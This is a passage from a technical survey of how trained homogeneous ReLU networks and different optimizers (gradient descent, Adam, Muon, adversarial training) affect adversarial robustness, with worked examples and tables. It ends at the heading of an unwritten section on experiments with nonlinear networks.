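A bias of −0.1 nearly quadruples the radius and makes the network more robust than a bias of −1 does. The radius is largest at a bias of −1/3, where it reaches 7.07. This is half the distance between two examples with opposite labels, and no classifier can exceed it on all the examples at once. More negative biases reduce the radius because the incoming weights become steeper, so a smaller perturbation can switch off an example's own neuron.

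So robustness doesn't require a large norm, and the network with a bias of −1 has a far larger norm than its robustness requires. The normalized margin falls with each row of the table, while the radius rises fivefold and then drops. Maximizing only the normalized margin would select the network in the first row, which is the least robust of the four.

The switching points also explain why a single gradient can mislead. At a training example of the bias-free network, the other 99 neurons receive an input of exactly zero. ReLU's slope at zero is usually taken to be zero, so the gradient includes only the example's own neuron, with a slope of 0.1. A linear approximation would then put the boundary at a distance of 1/0.1 = 10, compared with 5 for the biased network, although the true radius is 1.40.

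*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) derives a robustness guarantee from the linear region around the input. A linear estimate holds only within that region, so a large guaranteed radius requires the input to be far from both the region's boundary and the decision boundary. In the biased network both distances are 5, but in the bias-free network the input lies on the region's boundary, so the method guarantees nothing. The paper reports that the linear regions of normally trained networks are too small for a meaningful guarantee, and it adds a training penalty that pushes both boundaries away from the training examples.

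## How robust trained two-layer ReLU networks are

Because of scale invariance, only the limiting direction of the weights matters for robustness, and under gradient flow that is the direction of a KKT point. So if every KKT point for some training set has a small robustness radius, training on that set can't lead to a robust network, whatever the width and the starting weights. This argument avoids tracking gradient flow itself, which would be very hard for a network of arbitrary width.

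### One perturbation for a whole training set

Vardi and colleagues took this route for two-layer ReLU networks with hidden biases, where training adjusts both layers. The m training examples have length √d, where d is the input dimension. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different examples, and c the share of examples with the rarer label. The main assumption is

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

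so the examples must be few and nearly orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues then prove that a single vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_mx_m)

defeats every KKT point. Its length is O(√(d/(c²m))), meaning at most a constant times that expression. Subtracting z from any example with label +1 takes the output from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding z to any example with label −1 takes it from −1 to 1 or higher. The trained network therefore also misclassifies the perturbed examples from some finite time on.

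Robust networks exist for the same data. If no two examples have an inner product above d/2 in absolute value, a network with one neuron per example classifies them all correctly with a radius above √d/8.

With 3,332 orthogonal examples in 10,000 dimensions, half of each label, the constants in the proof give z a length of about 8.7. A network with biases of −1, like the earlier biased network for orthogonal inputs, has a radius of 50 on these examples. If both the dimension and the number of examples grow a hundredfold, z keeps its length but the radius of the biased network grows to 500. (The earlier comparison itself, with d orthogonal examples in d dimensions, exceeds the theorem's limit of about d/3.)

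The vector z depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation works on all the examples and on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might reach. In experiments, too, one perturbation often makes a network misclassify many images and often works on other networks.

### Why training doesn't find the protective biases

The KKT conditions tie each neuron's bias to its weights. At a KKT point, hidden neuron j satisfies

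w_j = a₁x₁ + … + a_mx_m and b_j = a₁ + … + a_m,

with the same coefficients in both equations, because a bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The coefficient aᵢ can be nonzero only if neuron j is on, or exactly at its threshold, at example i. Its sign is that of yᵢ times the neuron's output weight.

The robust network for d = 100 violates these equations. Its neuron j has w_j = 0.02x_j and is inactive on all the other examples, so its only nonzero coefficient is 0.02 and its bias would have to be +0.02, but the bias is −1. Scaling the network multiplies weights and biases by the same positive factor, so the bias would still have the wrong sign. Gradient flow therefore can't converge to that direction.

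The proof of the theorem has three steps. Take an example xᵢ with label +1.

1. Every training example has an output margin of exactly 1. An example with a larger margin would have a multiplier of zero, so its output could come only from its small inner products with the other examples. That would require some other example to have a very large multiplier, which would push that example's own margin above 1 and force its multiplier to be zero, a contradiction.

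2. Moving from xᵢ to xᵢ − z doesn't raise the input to any neuron with a positive output weight. Such a neuron's weight vector is a sum of the vectors y_qx_q with non-negative coefficients. Each y_qx_q has an inner product of at least d − mp with the sum y₁x₁ + … + y_mx_m, and the limit on m makes this number positive.

3. The same move raises the inputs to the neurons with negative output weights until they lower the output by at least 2. Some of these neurons may be off at xᵢ, but the KKT equations limit how far below their thresholds they can be. The first part of z brings them all up to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the output. A short vector is enough because these neurons need sizeable weights to give the examples with label −1 a margin of 1.

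The third step fails for the biased network, where the opposing neurons have an input of −1, 50 times further below the threshold than the KKT equations would allow for weights of that size.

### Experiments with more data than the theorem allows

Vardi and colleagues trained networks of width 1,000 on random points in d dimensions, with random labels and d between 100 and 1,000. The number of examples ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, which is 32 to about 31,600 at d = 1,000. They raised the learning rate during training and stopped once the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

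They counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the examples were on the margin in every setting. They then moved all of these examples along the theorem's direction, which they computed as a sum over the examples on the margin, and recorded the shortest distance that flipped every prediction. It was far below √d in every case. In another experiment with d examples, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected this distance.

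This test avoids the numerical problems of gradient attacks because it only checks the sign of the output along one fixed direction. It also covers cases well outside the theorem's assumptions. For 32 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the theorem requires all inner products between different examples to be below about 9.4, but their typical size is about 32. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit on the number of examples, m, can be relaxed considerably, and a version of their theorem restricts only the examples on the margin. That version doesn't cover the larger experiments either, because nearly all their examples were on the margin.

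For the largest training sets, however, it isn't clear that a robust network of the same size existed. The robust construction needs one neuron per example, and these networks had 1,000 neurons for up to 31,600 examples. The widest networks in the other experiment had at least eight neurons per example, so a robust solution did exist for them. Because the labels were random, the experiments can only show how robust a network is on memorized examples, not on new ones.

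### Clusters and new examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result to new examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The examples scatter around them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The training set can be much larger than the dimension d because only the cluster means, not the individual examples, have to be nearly orthogonal.

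If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include every cluster, then with high probability every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly. But the perturbation z = η(y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k), where μ_j is the mean of cluster j and y_j is its label, flips the prediction on almost all of them. Its length is O(√(d/(c²k))), where c is now the share of clusters with the less common label. A network with one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μ_j/d and bias −2, also classifies new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

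A linear classifier shows where the √k comes from. With weights (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d and orthogonal means, its output at each cluster mean is ±1. The weight vector has length √(k/d), so each mean is √(d/k) from the decision boundary. This classifier is sensitive to changes in all k cluster directions at once, while the robust network is sensitive near each cluster only to changes in that cluster's direction. Frei and colleagues prove that KKT points are also sensitive to all k directions at once, even though they are ReLU networks.

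The theorem doesn't rule out robustness when there are few clusters. With two orthogonal clusters of opposite labels, √(d/k) is √(d/2), the largest possible robust radius. Quadrupling the number of clusters halves √(d/k), although the distance between them stays the same. If the points within each cluster are close together, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would keep a robust radius of order √d, so the weakness isn't inevitable with these data.

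With σ = 1, orthogonal means and ten clusters, the noise condition requires roughly 50 million input dimensions, while a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. With σ = 1/√d, the condition allows about 300 clusters for inputs with 150,528 dimensions. Frei and colleagues point out that their conditions also make the data linearly separable. They conjecture that the result still holds with many more clusters, when the data are no longer linearly separable.

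### Feature averaging

The KKT argument shows that the trained network is fragile but doesn't say what function it computes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured an answer for training from small weights. On orthogonal clusters, they expected a ReLU network to end up close to a multiple of

F(x) = σ(u₊·x) − σ(u₋·x),

where u₊ is the sum of the cluster means with label +1 and u₋ the sum of those with label −1. Every active neuron would then point towards the average of one class.

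At a cluster mean, this function has a radius of exactly √(d/k). One of the sums inside σ equals d there, and the other equals 0. The best attack changes both at once, and their difference has a slope of √(kd), so the boundary is at a distance of d/√(kd) = √(d/k). The merged two-neuron network from the earlier comparison is the case d = k = 100, with a radius of 1.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. They analyze gradient descent over a finite number of steps rather than in the limit of infinitely many. After enough steps, each hidden weight vector is close to λu₊/d or λu₋/d, and the biases are small. The factor λ can vary with time and has no upper bound, but it hardly affects the predictions.

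This result is more specific than the KKT theorems and avoids the question of slow convergence, but it needs more assumptions. The starting weights must be very small, and the dimension must grow at least like k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is around ten billion dimensions, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues note that these requirements may be stricter than necessary. In their experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the neurons still averaged the clusters of each class.

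### Labels for individual clusters

Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, instead of its class, and grouped the clusters into two classes only after training. Under similar assumptions, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster mean, and the two-class predictions have a robustness radius of order √d.

The finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but has the sum of the cluster means in each neuron's class added to that neuron's weights, and perturbations of order √(d/k) change its predictions. Robustness therefore also depends on gradient descent learning separate neurons rather than mixed ones.

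The weight norm can affect the robustness of this two-class predictor, even though the network is homogeneous. The predictor adds the softmax probabilities of the clusters in each class and picks the class with the larger total. Scaling the outputs doesn't change which cluster has the highest probability, but it can change which total is larger. The proof of scale invariance doesn't apply here because it requires a prediction rule based on the sign or the largest output.

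Suppose there are ten clusters, five per class, and at each cluster mean the network outputs λ for the correct cluster and 0 for the others. The radius falls to 0.41√d as λ approaches 0. It is about 0.60√d at λ = 2.3 and 0.71√d, or half the distance between two means, at λ = 10. The theorem requires λ to be at least of order log k. If the prediction were the class of the single most likely cluster, rather than the class with the largest sum of probabilities, the radius would be 0.71√d at every scale.

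In their robustness experiments, Li and colleagues used a different rule, which adds the logits of one class and subtracts those of the other. This rule is scale-invariant, but for ten perfectly separated clusters its radius is only 0.41√d, compared with 0.32√d for feature averaging. Their experiments may therefore understate how much cluster labels can improve robustness. Networks trained on all ten classes still had higher robust accuracy than networks trained on two merged classes, both on the artificial clusters and, with an 18-layer residual network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments used standard PGD, which can be sensitive to the scale of the logits, so repeating them with a scale-independent attack would make the results more convincing.

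### A different activation function

Min and Vidal kept the two-class labels and changed the activation. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, network computes

f(θ; x) = Σ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x)^p/‖wⱼ‖^(p−1),

where p is now a power. At p = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU network without biases. Multiplying θ by α multiplies vⱼ by α, the numerator by α^p and the denominator by α^(p−1), so the network has order 2 for every p, and scale invariance holds as it does for ReLU.

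Min and Vidal compare two classifiers on k clusters whose means have length 1. The first has neurons along the class averages, and perturbations slightly longer than 1/√k fool it. The second has one neuron per cluster and raises each neuron's output to a power p of at least 2. It withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, half the distance between two means, because the power weakens attacks that spread a small change over many clusters. For example, a perturbation of length s spread evenly over 50 opposing clusters produces a total response of √50·s, or about 7.1s, at p = 1 and 50(s/√50)³, or about 0.14s³, at p = 3.

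The power also changes which of the two classifiers has the larger normalized margin. The table compares their margins for 50 clusters per class, with balanced neurons and an output margin of 1 at every cluster mean.

| Power p | ‖θ‖², class averages | Radius | ‖θ‖², one neuron per cluster | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |

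At p = 1 the averaging network needs far less norm, but at p = 3 it needs about seven times as much squared norm. A preference for small weights at a fixed output margin therefore favours the fragile network with ordinary ReLU and the robust one with p = 3. (The table compares only these two solutions, and others might have a smaller norm.)

The same switch appears early in training. When the starting weights are small, neurons first turn and only later grow. Min and Vidal show that a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Each input is multiplied by its label and by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine of its angle to the neuron. Suppose a neuron lies between two positive cluster means, 30 degrees from one and 60 degrees from the other. At p = 1 both means have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average. At p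 = 2 it doesn't turn. At p = 3 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so it turns towards the nearer mean.

In 2024 the proof covered only the first phase of training, on a training set made up of the cluster means alone, and the final outcome was still a conjecture. Min and Vidal tested the conjecture with 2,000 neurons and ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. At p = 1 the trained network was close to the averaging classifier, while at p = 3 it was close to the classifier with separate clusters and much more robust. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal means, without training on adversarial examples.

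Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using ordinary starting weights and the Adam optimizer. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly better than with ReLU. But the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the mechanism from the theory can't fully explain the gain in robustness. The hidden outputs were more varied than in ReLU networks, and Min and Vidal suspect this variety is the reason. pReLU networks were also more robust when trained to tell all ten digits apart, a task without hidden subclasses, and this held under several types of attack.

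### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

A network's initial weights can make it fragile in a way that its limiting direction doesn't show. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks whose hidden weights are trained while their m output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The hidden weights start out random, with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and the training inputs lie in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space.

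The gradient for each hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the data subspace. Training without a penalty therefore never changes the part of a weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace. This part does not affect the outputs at the training inputs, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an input out of the subspace.

As a rough estimate, if half the neurons are on at some input and the subspace leaves out 90% of the dimensions, the output's slope in the perpendicular directions is about √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67. With an output margin of 5, the attacker reaches the boundary by moving the input about 5/0.67 = 7.5. For d = 10,000 and inputs of length √d = 100, that is 7.5% of the input's length.

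Multiplying the starting weights by 0.1 before training improves robustness because it leaves a smaller perpendicular part in the trained weights. This is consistent with scale invariance, which applies to scaling the weights after training. The last row of the table holds if training continues to the same margin and half the neurons are again on.

| Change | Output margin | Perpendicular slope | Distance to the boundary |
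|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.67 | 7.5 |
| Trained weights × 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 7.5 |
| Starting weights × 0.1, then training | 5 | 0.067 | 75 |

Scaling down the starting weights shrinks only the slope, because training rebuilds the part of the weights within the subspace until the loss is low. This changes the direction of the final parameters, which scaling the trained weights does not do.

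A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² works in a similar way. It shrinks the parts of each weight vector within the subspace and perpendicular to it, but the training loss counteracts this shrinkage only within the subspace. Under gradient flow the perpendicular part decays as e^(−λt), so the parameters turn towards the subspace. Robustness improves because of this change in direction, not because the norm is smaller.

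Longer training without a penalty also improves robustness, but very slowly. The perpendicular part of the hidden weights stays fixed while the output margin grows roughly like ln t, so doubling the distance requires squaring the training time. At a KKT point, the hidden weights are combinations of training inputs and have no perpendicular part, so the fragility in these directions vanishes in the limit. Networks trained on nearly orthogonal clusters, however, are fragile even in the limit.

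### What each conclusion depends on

All of these networks are homogeneous, but only some are robust after training, depending on the data, labels, activation and starting weights. In the table, all inputs or cluster means have length √d.

| Setting | Perturbation that fools the network | Training covered | Conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, m nearly orthogonal examples | O(√(d/m)) | any start that leads to a fit | near-orthogonality and a small training set |
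| ReLU, k nearly orthogonal clusters | O(√(d/k)) | any start that leads to a fit | many clusters per class |
| ReLU, k orthogonal clusters, two labels | order √(d/k) | very small starting weights | labels that merge the clusters |
| ReLU, k orthogonal clusters, k labels | order √d | very small starting weights | a label for each cluster |
| pReLU, k orthogonal clusters, two labels | about √(d/2) | gradient flow | the activation function |
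| ReLU, data in a subspace | proportional to margin divided by starting scale | finite training time | starting weights outside the subspace |

(The bounds in the first two rows treat the share of the rarer label as fixed.)

The results for ReLU and pReLU are compatible because changing the activation changes the KKT points. The negative results also don't imply that maximizing the normalized margin always harms robustness. In the two-neuron network with training points −1 and +1, the only KKT direction is also the most robust one.

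Vardi and colleagues leave open whether their negative results extend to deeper ReLU networks and whether another optimizer has an implicit bias towards robust networks. Such an optimizer would have to avoid these KKT directions, because all of them are fragile on nearly orthogonal data.

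## Which weight norm suits which perturbation

Other optimizers can approach a different weight direction than gradient descent does because they favour weights that are small in a different norm. Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies every norm by ten, so scale invariance holds for any norm. But the direction that reaches a given output margin with the smallest weights depends on which norm measures their size. In a linear classifier, each way of measuring the attacker's perturbation has a matching weight norm.

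### Dual norms

A perturbation δ changes the output of a linear classifier f(x) = w·x by w·δ. If δ has size s, the largest possible change is s‖w‖_*, where

‖w‖_* = max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

is the dual of the norm that measures δ. An attacker must change the output by |w·x| to reach the decision boundary, so the distance to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖_*.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who may change every coordinate by s gains s|wᵢ| from each one. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, because an attacker with a fixed total change gains most by putting all of it on the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ|. So protection against ℓ∞ perturbations requires weights with a small ℓ1 norm relative to the output.

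For w = (3, 4) and the input (2, 1), the output is 10 and the Euclidean radius is 10/5 = 2. The ℓ∞ radius is 10/(3 + 4) = 10/7, about 1.43, and the perturbation is (−10/7, −10/7). The ℓ1 radius is 10/4 = 2.5, and the perturbation is (0, −2.5). Multiplying w by ten leaves all three radii unchanged, but changing its direction can raise one radius while lowering another. The table gives the radii at (2, 1) for four directions.

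| Direction of w | Euclidean radius | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| (2, 1) | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |
| (3, 4) | 2 | 1.43 | 2.5 |

The bold figures are the largest radii that any direction can reach. No direction is best for all three kinds of perturbation.

The term "ℓ∞ margin" has two different meanings in the literature. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) use it for the output margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, naming it after the perturbation it protects against. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* uses it for the output margin divided by a power of the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. In a linear classifier, a large margin of this second kind protects against ℓ1 perturbations.

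Deep networks have no such exact formula. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate the radius to first order as the output margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's input gradient. Scaling the weights of a homogeneous network doesn't change this ratio either. But the approximation can fail badly, as it did for the earlier bias-free network with 100 orthogonal inputs.

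### Steepest descent in different norms

Among all steps of a given Euclidean length, gradient descent takes the one that lowers the loss most, to first order. Steepest descent generalizes this to any norm. With the ℓ1 norm, it changes only the parameter whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, which is coordinate descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, it changes every parameter by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, which is sign descent.

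Suppose the training set is the single example (2, 1) with label +1. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to w then always points along (2, 1). Gradient descent adds multiples of (2, 1) to the weights, coordinate descent adds multiples of (1, 0), and sign descent adds multiples of (1, 1). Each method approaches the direction with the largest radius in the dual of its own norm. Coordinate descent therefore protects best against ℓ∞ perturbations, and sign descent against ℓ1 perturbations.

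*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the first half of this argument to homogeneous networks trained with the exponential loss by steepest flow, the limit of steepest descent with infinitely small steps. If the summed loss falls below 1, every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, with the algorithm's norm in place of the Euclidean one. Lyu and Li proved the Euclidean case, in which steepest flow is gradient flow.

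Lyu and Li's proof split the velocity into a part along θ and a part perpendicular to it, which works only for the Euclidean norm. The proof in *Flavors of Margin* compares growth rates instead. Let v be the speed ‖dθ/dt‖, which equals the dual norm of the loss gradient. The loss falls at the rate v². Euler's theorem shows that −∇ℒ·θ is at least Lℒ ln(1/ℒ), and the definition of the dual norm shows that it is at most v‖θ‖. Therefore

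d/dt ln ln(1/ℒ) = v²/(ℒ ln(1/ℒ)) ≥ Lv/‖θ‖ ≥ L·d/dt ln‖θ‖,

so the smoothed margin ln(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖^L never falls.

The second half of the argument, from the algorithm's norm to the perturbation it protects against, holds only for linear classifiers, because their parameters are the weights w that the attacker exploits. In a deep network, the theorem constrains a norm of θ, and the dual of that norm has no general relation to distances in the input space.

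### Adam and the stability constant

Adam, the optimizer used to train many large language models, moves each parameter by −ηm/√v, where m and v are here running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly compared with these averages, m/√v is close to +1 or −1. Adam then resembles sign descent, which would favour a small ℓ∞ norm of the weights.

Yet Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a Euclidean bias for Adam. Their version uses the current gradient in place of the momentum term m and keeps the stability constant, a small positive number in the denominator that prevents division by zero. As training drives the gradients to zero, this constant dominates the denominator, so every parameter has almost the same denominator and Adam turns into gradient descent.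 RMSProp behaves the same way. AdaGrad sums all past squared gradients instead of averaging them, so each parameter keeps its own denominator, and the limit minimizes a weighted Euclidean norm whose weights depend on the starting point.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* keeps the momentum and sets the constant to zero, on the grounds that it is usually negligible in practice. Adam's limiting direction is then a KKT direction for the ℓ∞ norm. This result needs several assumptions that the Euclidean one does not. The network must be smooth in its parameters, which rules out ReLU but allows squared ReLU. The direction of the weights must converge, and the limit must have a positive margin. The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite.

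Which analysis fits a real run depends on how far training goes. Suppose Adam adds a constant of 10⁻⁸ to √v and trains on one example with the exponential loss. If the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights has entries around 1, the entries of the loss gradient drop below the constant once the output margin exceeds about 18. Adam can resemble sign descent before that point and gradient descent long after it.

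### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, takes the running average of each matrix's gradient and sets the average's nonzero singular values to 1, so the update stretches no vector. Under the same assumptions, except that the learning rate needn't fall steadily, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* shows that Muon's limit is a KKT direction for the norm given by the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices.

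Practitioners often train the matrices with Muon and the remaining parameters u with Adam. The norm is then

max { (η_A/η_M)·(largest spectral norm), ‖u‖∞ },

where η_A and η_M are the base learning rates of Adam and Muon. Changing the ratio of the learning rates changes which solution counts as small, so it can change the direction of the weights and with it the robustness.

The paper's experiments used two-layer networks trained to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Training stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁸, with a stability constant of 10⁻²⁰. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. The paper leaves open what this means for adversarial robustness.

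### When Adam favours no fixed norm

The condition on the learning rate matters. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam without the stability constant and with learning rates proportional to t^α. If α > 1/L − 1/2, which includes a constant rate for every order L above 2, Adam has no fixed norm. For deep linear networks, they prove that no squared norm or other non-constant convex function describes where Adam ends up for every dataset and starting point.

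The cause is the way Adam averages squared gradients. Up to a correction that vanishes with time, the average is

v(t) = c₂e^(−c₂t) ∫ e^(c₂s) g(s)² ds,

where g is the gradient and c₂ sets how fast old gradients fade. If g² shrinks fast enough, the integral converges. From then on v is a fixed vector times e^(−c₂t), and the early gradients, which depend on the starting point, never lose their influence. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate learning rate for every parameter. Its limit points are KKT directions for a weighted Euclidean norm, and the weights differ from run to run.

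A rough calculation explains the threshold. Gronich and Vardi show that the loss falls roughly like e^(−c₂t/2), so the output margins grow like t and the parameter norm like t^(1/L). The parameters therefore move at a speed of order t^(1/L − 1). Under Adam, this speed is also t^α·|g|·e^(c₂t/2), so |g|e^(c₂t/2) must be of order t^(1/L − 1 − α). The integral of the square of |g|e^(c₂t/2) converges exactly when α > 1/L − 1/2.

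For a four-layer network, the ℓ∞ result applies to learning rates that fall faster than t^(−0.75), and no fixed norm exists for rates that fall more slowly than t^(−0.25). For rates in between, Gronich and Vardi prove an ℓ∞ bias only if the gradient's direction converges to a vector without zero entries. The speed at which the loss falls hardly depends on the schedule above the lower threshold. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, c₂ is about 0.001, so the loss eventually falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps.

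### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Adversarial training makes the perturbation part of the loss. For a linear classifier and perturbations of size up to ε, the worst-case output margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_*.

With w = (3, 4), the input (2, 1) and ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, it is 10 − 7 = 3.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues prove that steepest flow in an ℓ_r norm maximizes the smallest worst-case margin divided by ‖w‖_r, provided that some linear classifier withstands all the allowed perturbations. The perturbation determines the weight norm in the numerator of this ratio, and the optimizer determines the one in the denominator. The result extends *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2020), which covers gradient descent.

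With the single example (2, 1) and ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent approaches the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε below 1 and (1, 0) for larger ε. The next table compares the ℓ∞ radii the three methods reach.

| ε in training | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At ε = 0.5, all three classifiers withstand the perturbations they trained on, but only the one trained with coordinate descent reaches the largest possible radius. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues prove in general that the choice of optimizer stops mattering as ε approaches that radius.

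With Euclidean perturbations and gradient descent, the two norms are the same. The ratio is then y(w·x)/‖w‖ − ε. Subtracting the same ε from every ratio doesn't change their order, so adversarial training reaches the same weight direction as ordinary training.

Adversarial training approaches these limits as slowly as ordinary training approaches its own. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss with ℓ∞ perturbations reaches the robust max-margin direction at any constant step size, while the 2020 result required steps exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. The error in the direction shrinks like ln ln t/ln t, and the paper gives a two-point dataset on which it shrinks no faster. On that dataset, adversarial training leads to the direction (1, 0), whereas ordinary training would lead to (2, 1).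 After a million steps, the formula still gives an error of about 0.19, or 11 degrees.

### The price of a mismatch

The dual norm gives the largest radius on the training set, but the best norm for new examples also depends on the data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues compare upper bounds on the robust test error of linear classifiers that maximize the robust margin relative to the ℓ1 or the Euclidean norm. The table gives the main terms of their bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations in 512 dimensions, without a common factor of 1/(2√m) for m training examples. A sparse vector here has four entries of ±1 and zeros elsewhere, and a dense one has ±1 in every entry.

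| True classifier | Inputs | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |
| sparse | dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| dense | sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
| dense | dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |

If both the true classifier and the inputs are sparse, the Euclidean norm has the better bound without perturbations, but the ℓ1 norm has the better one once ε exceeds 0.26. If the true classifier is dense and the inputs are sparse, the Euclidean norm has the better bound at every ε the true classifier can withstand. So the dual norm isn't always the best choice, although these are upper bounds and the actual errors may rank differently.

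In simulations, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues drew synthetic data, used coordinate descent to find the largest perturbation size ε that a linear classifier could withstand on the training set, and then trained with smaller values of ε. With dense data and a dense true classifier, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized similarly without perturbations. Under adversarial training with few examples, however, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was over 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent. This advantage was larger than the bounds had predicted.

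The architecture can change the effective norm as much as the optimizer does. In a diagonal linear network, each weight of a linear classifier is a difference of squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and training adjusts aᵢ and bᵢ. The network is homogeneous of order 2. For a positive wᵢ, the parameters with the smallest squared Euclidean norm are aᵢ = √wᵢ and bᵢ = 0, which add wᵢ to the total. For w = (3, 4), the smallest squared norm is 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ1 norm of w. Favoring a small Euclidean norm in the parameters therefore favors a small ℓ1 norm in the classifier. In the simulations, gradient descent on this network also generalized much better than gradient descent on w. The proof guarantees only a KKT point, which may not have the smallest ℓ1 norm.

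### Adversarial training of homogeneous networks

For nonlinear networks, Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, study gradient flow on perturbed inputs. They show that the limiting direction is a KKT direction of a max-margin problem whose constraints apply to the adversarial examples. With exact worst-case perturbations, as Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues restate the theorem, the problem is to minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to

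y·f(θ; x + δ) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y) and every δ of size up to ε.

The theorem requires that scaling the parameters doesn't change the perturbation, and that the adversarial loss goes to zero. The first condition makes the worst-case margin homogeneous of order L, like the ordinary margin. Dividing the worst-case margin by ‖θ‖^L therefore gives a normalized adversarial margin that depends only on the direction of θ. The fast gradient sign method satisfies the first condition because multiplying the gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs.

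A positive normalized adversarial margin is much more informative about robustness than an ordinary one. If the perturbations are the true worst cases, it guarantees a radius above ε on every training example. For the 100 orthogonal inputs discussed earlier, the bias-free network, with a radius of 1.40, was a better solution to the ordinary max-margin problem than the biased one, with a radius of 5. At ε = 4 in the Euclidean norm, the bias-free network violates the adversarial margin constraints at every scale. The biased network's worst-case margin is 0.2, and multiplying its squared norm by five, from 204 to 1,020, raises that margin to 1.

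Projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, in which case the guarantee covers only the perturbations it finds. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches a low adversarial loss or which KKT direction it approaches. Researchers have proved only for linear models that adversarial training in these different norms reaches the largest robust margin.

### Experiments with nonlinear networks

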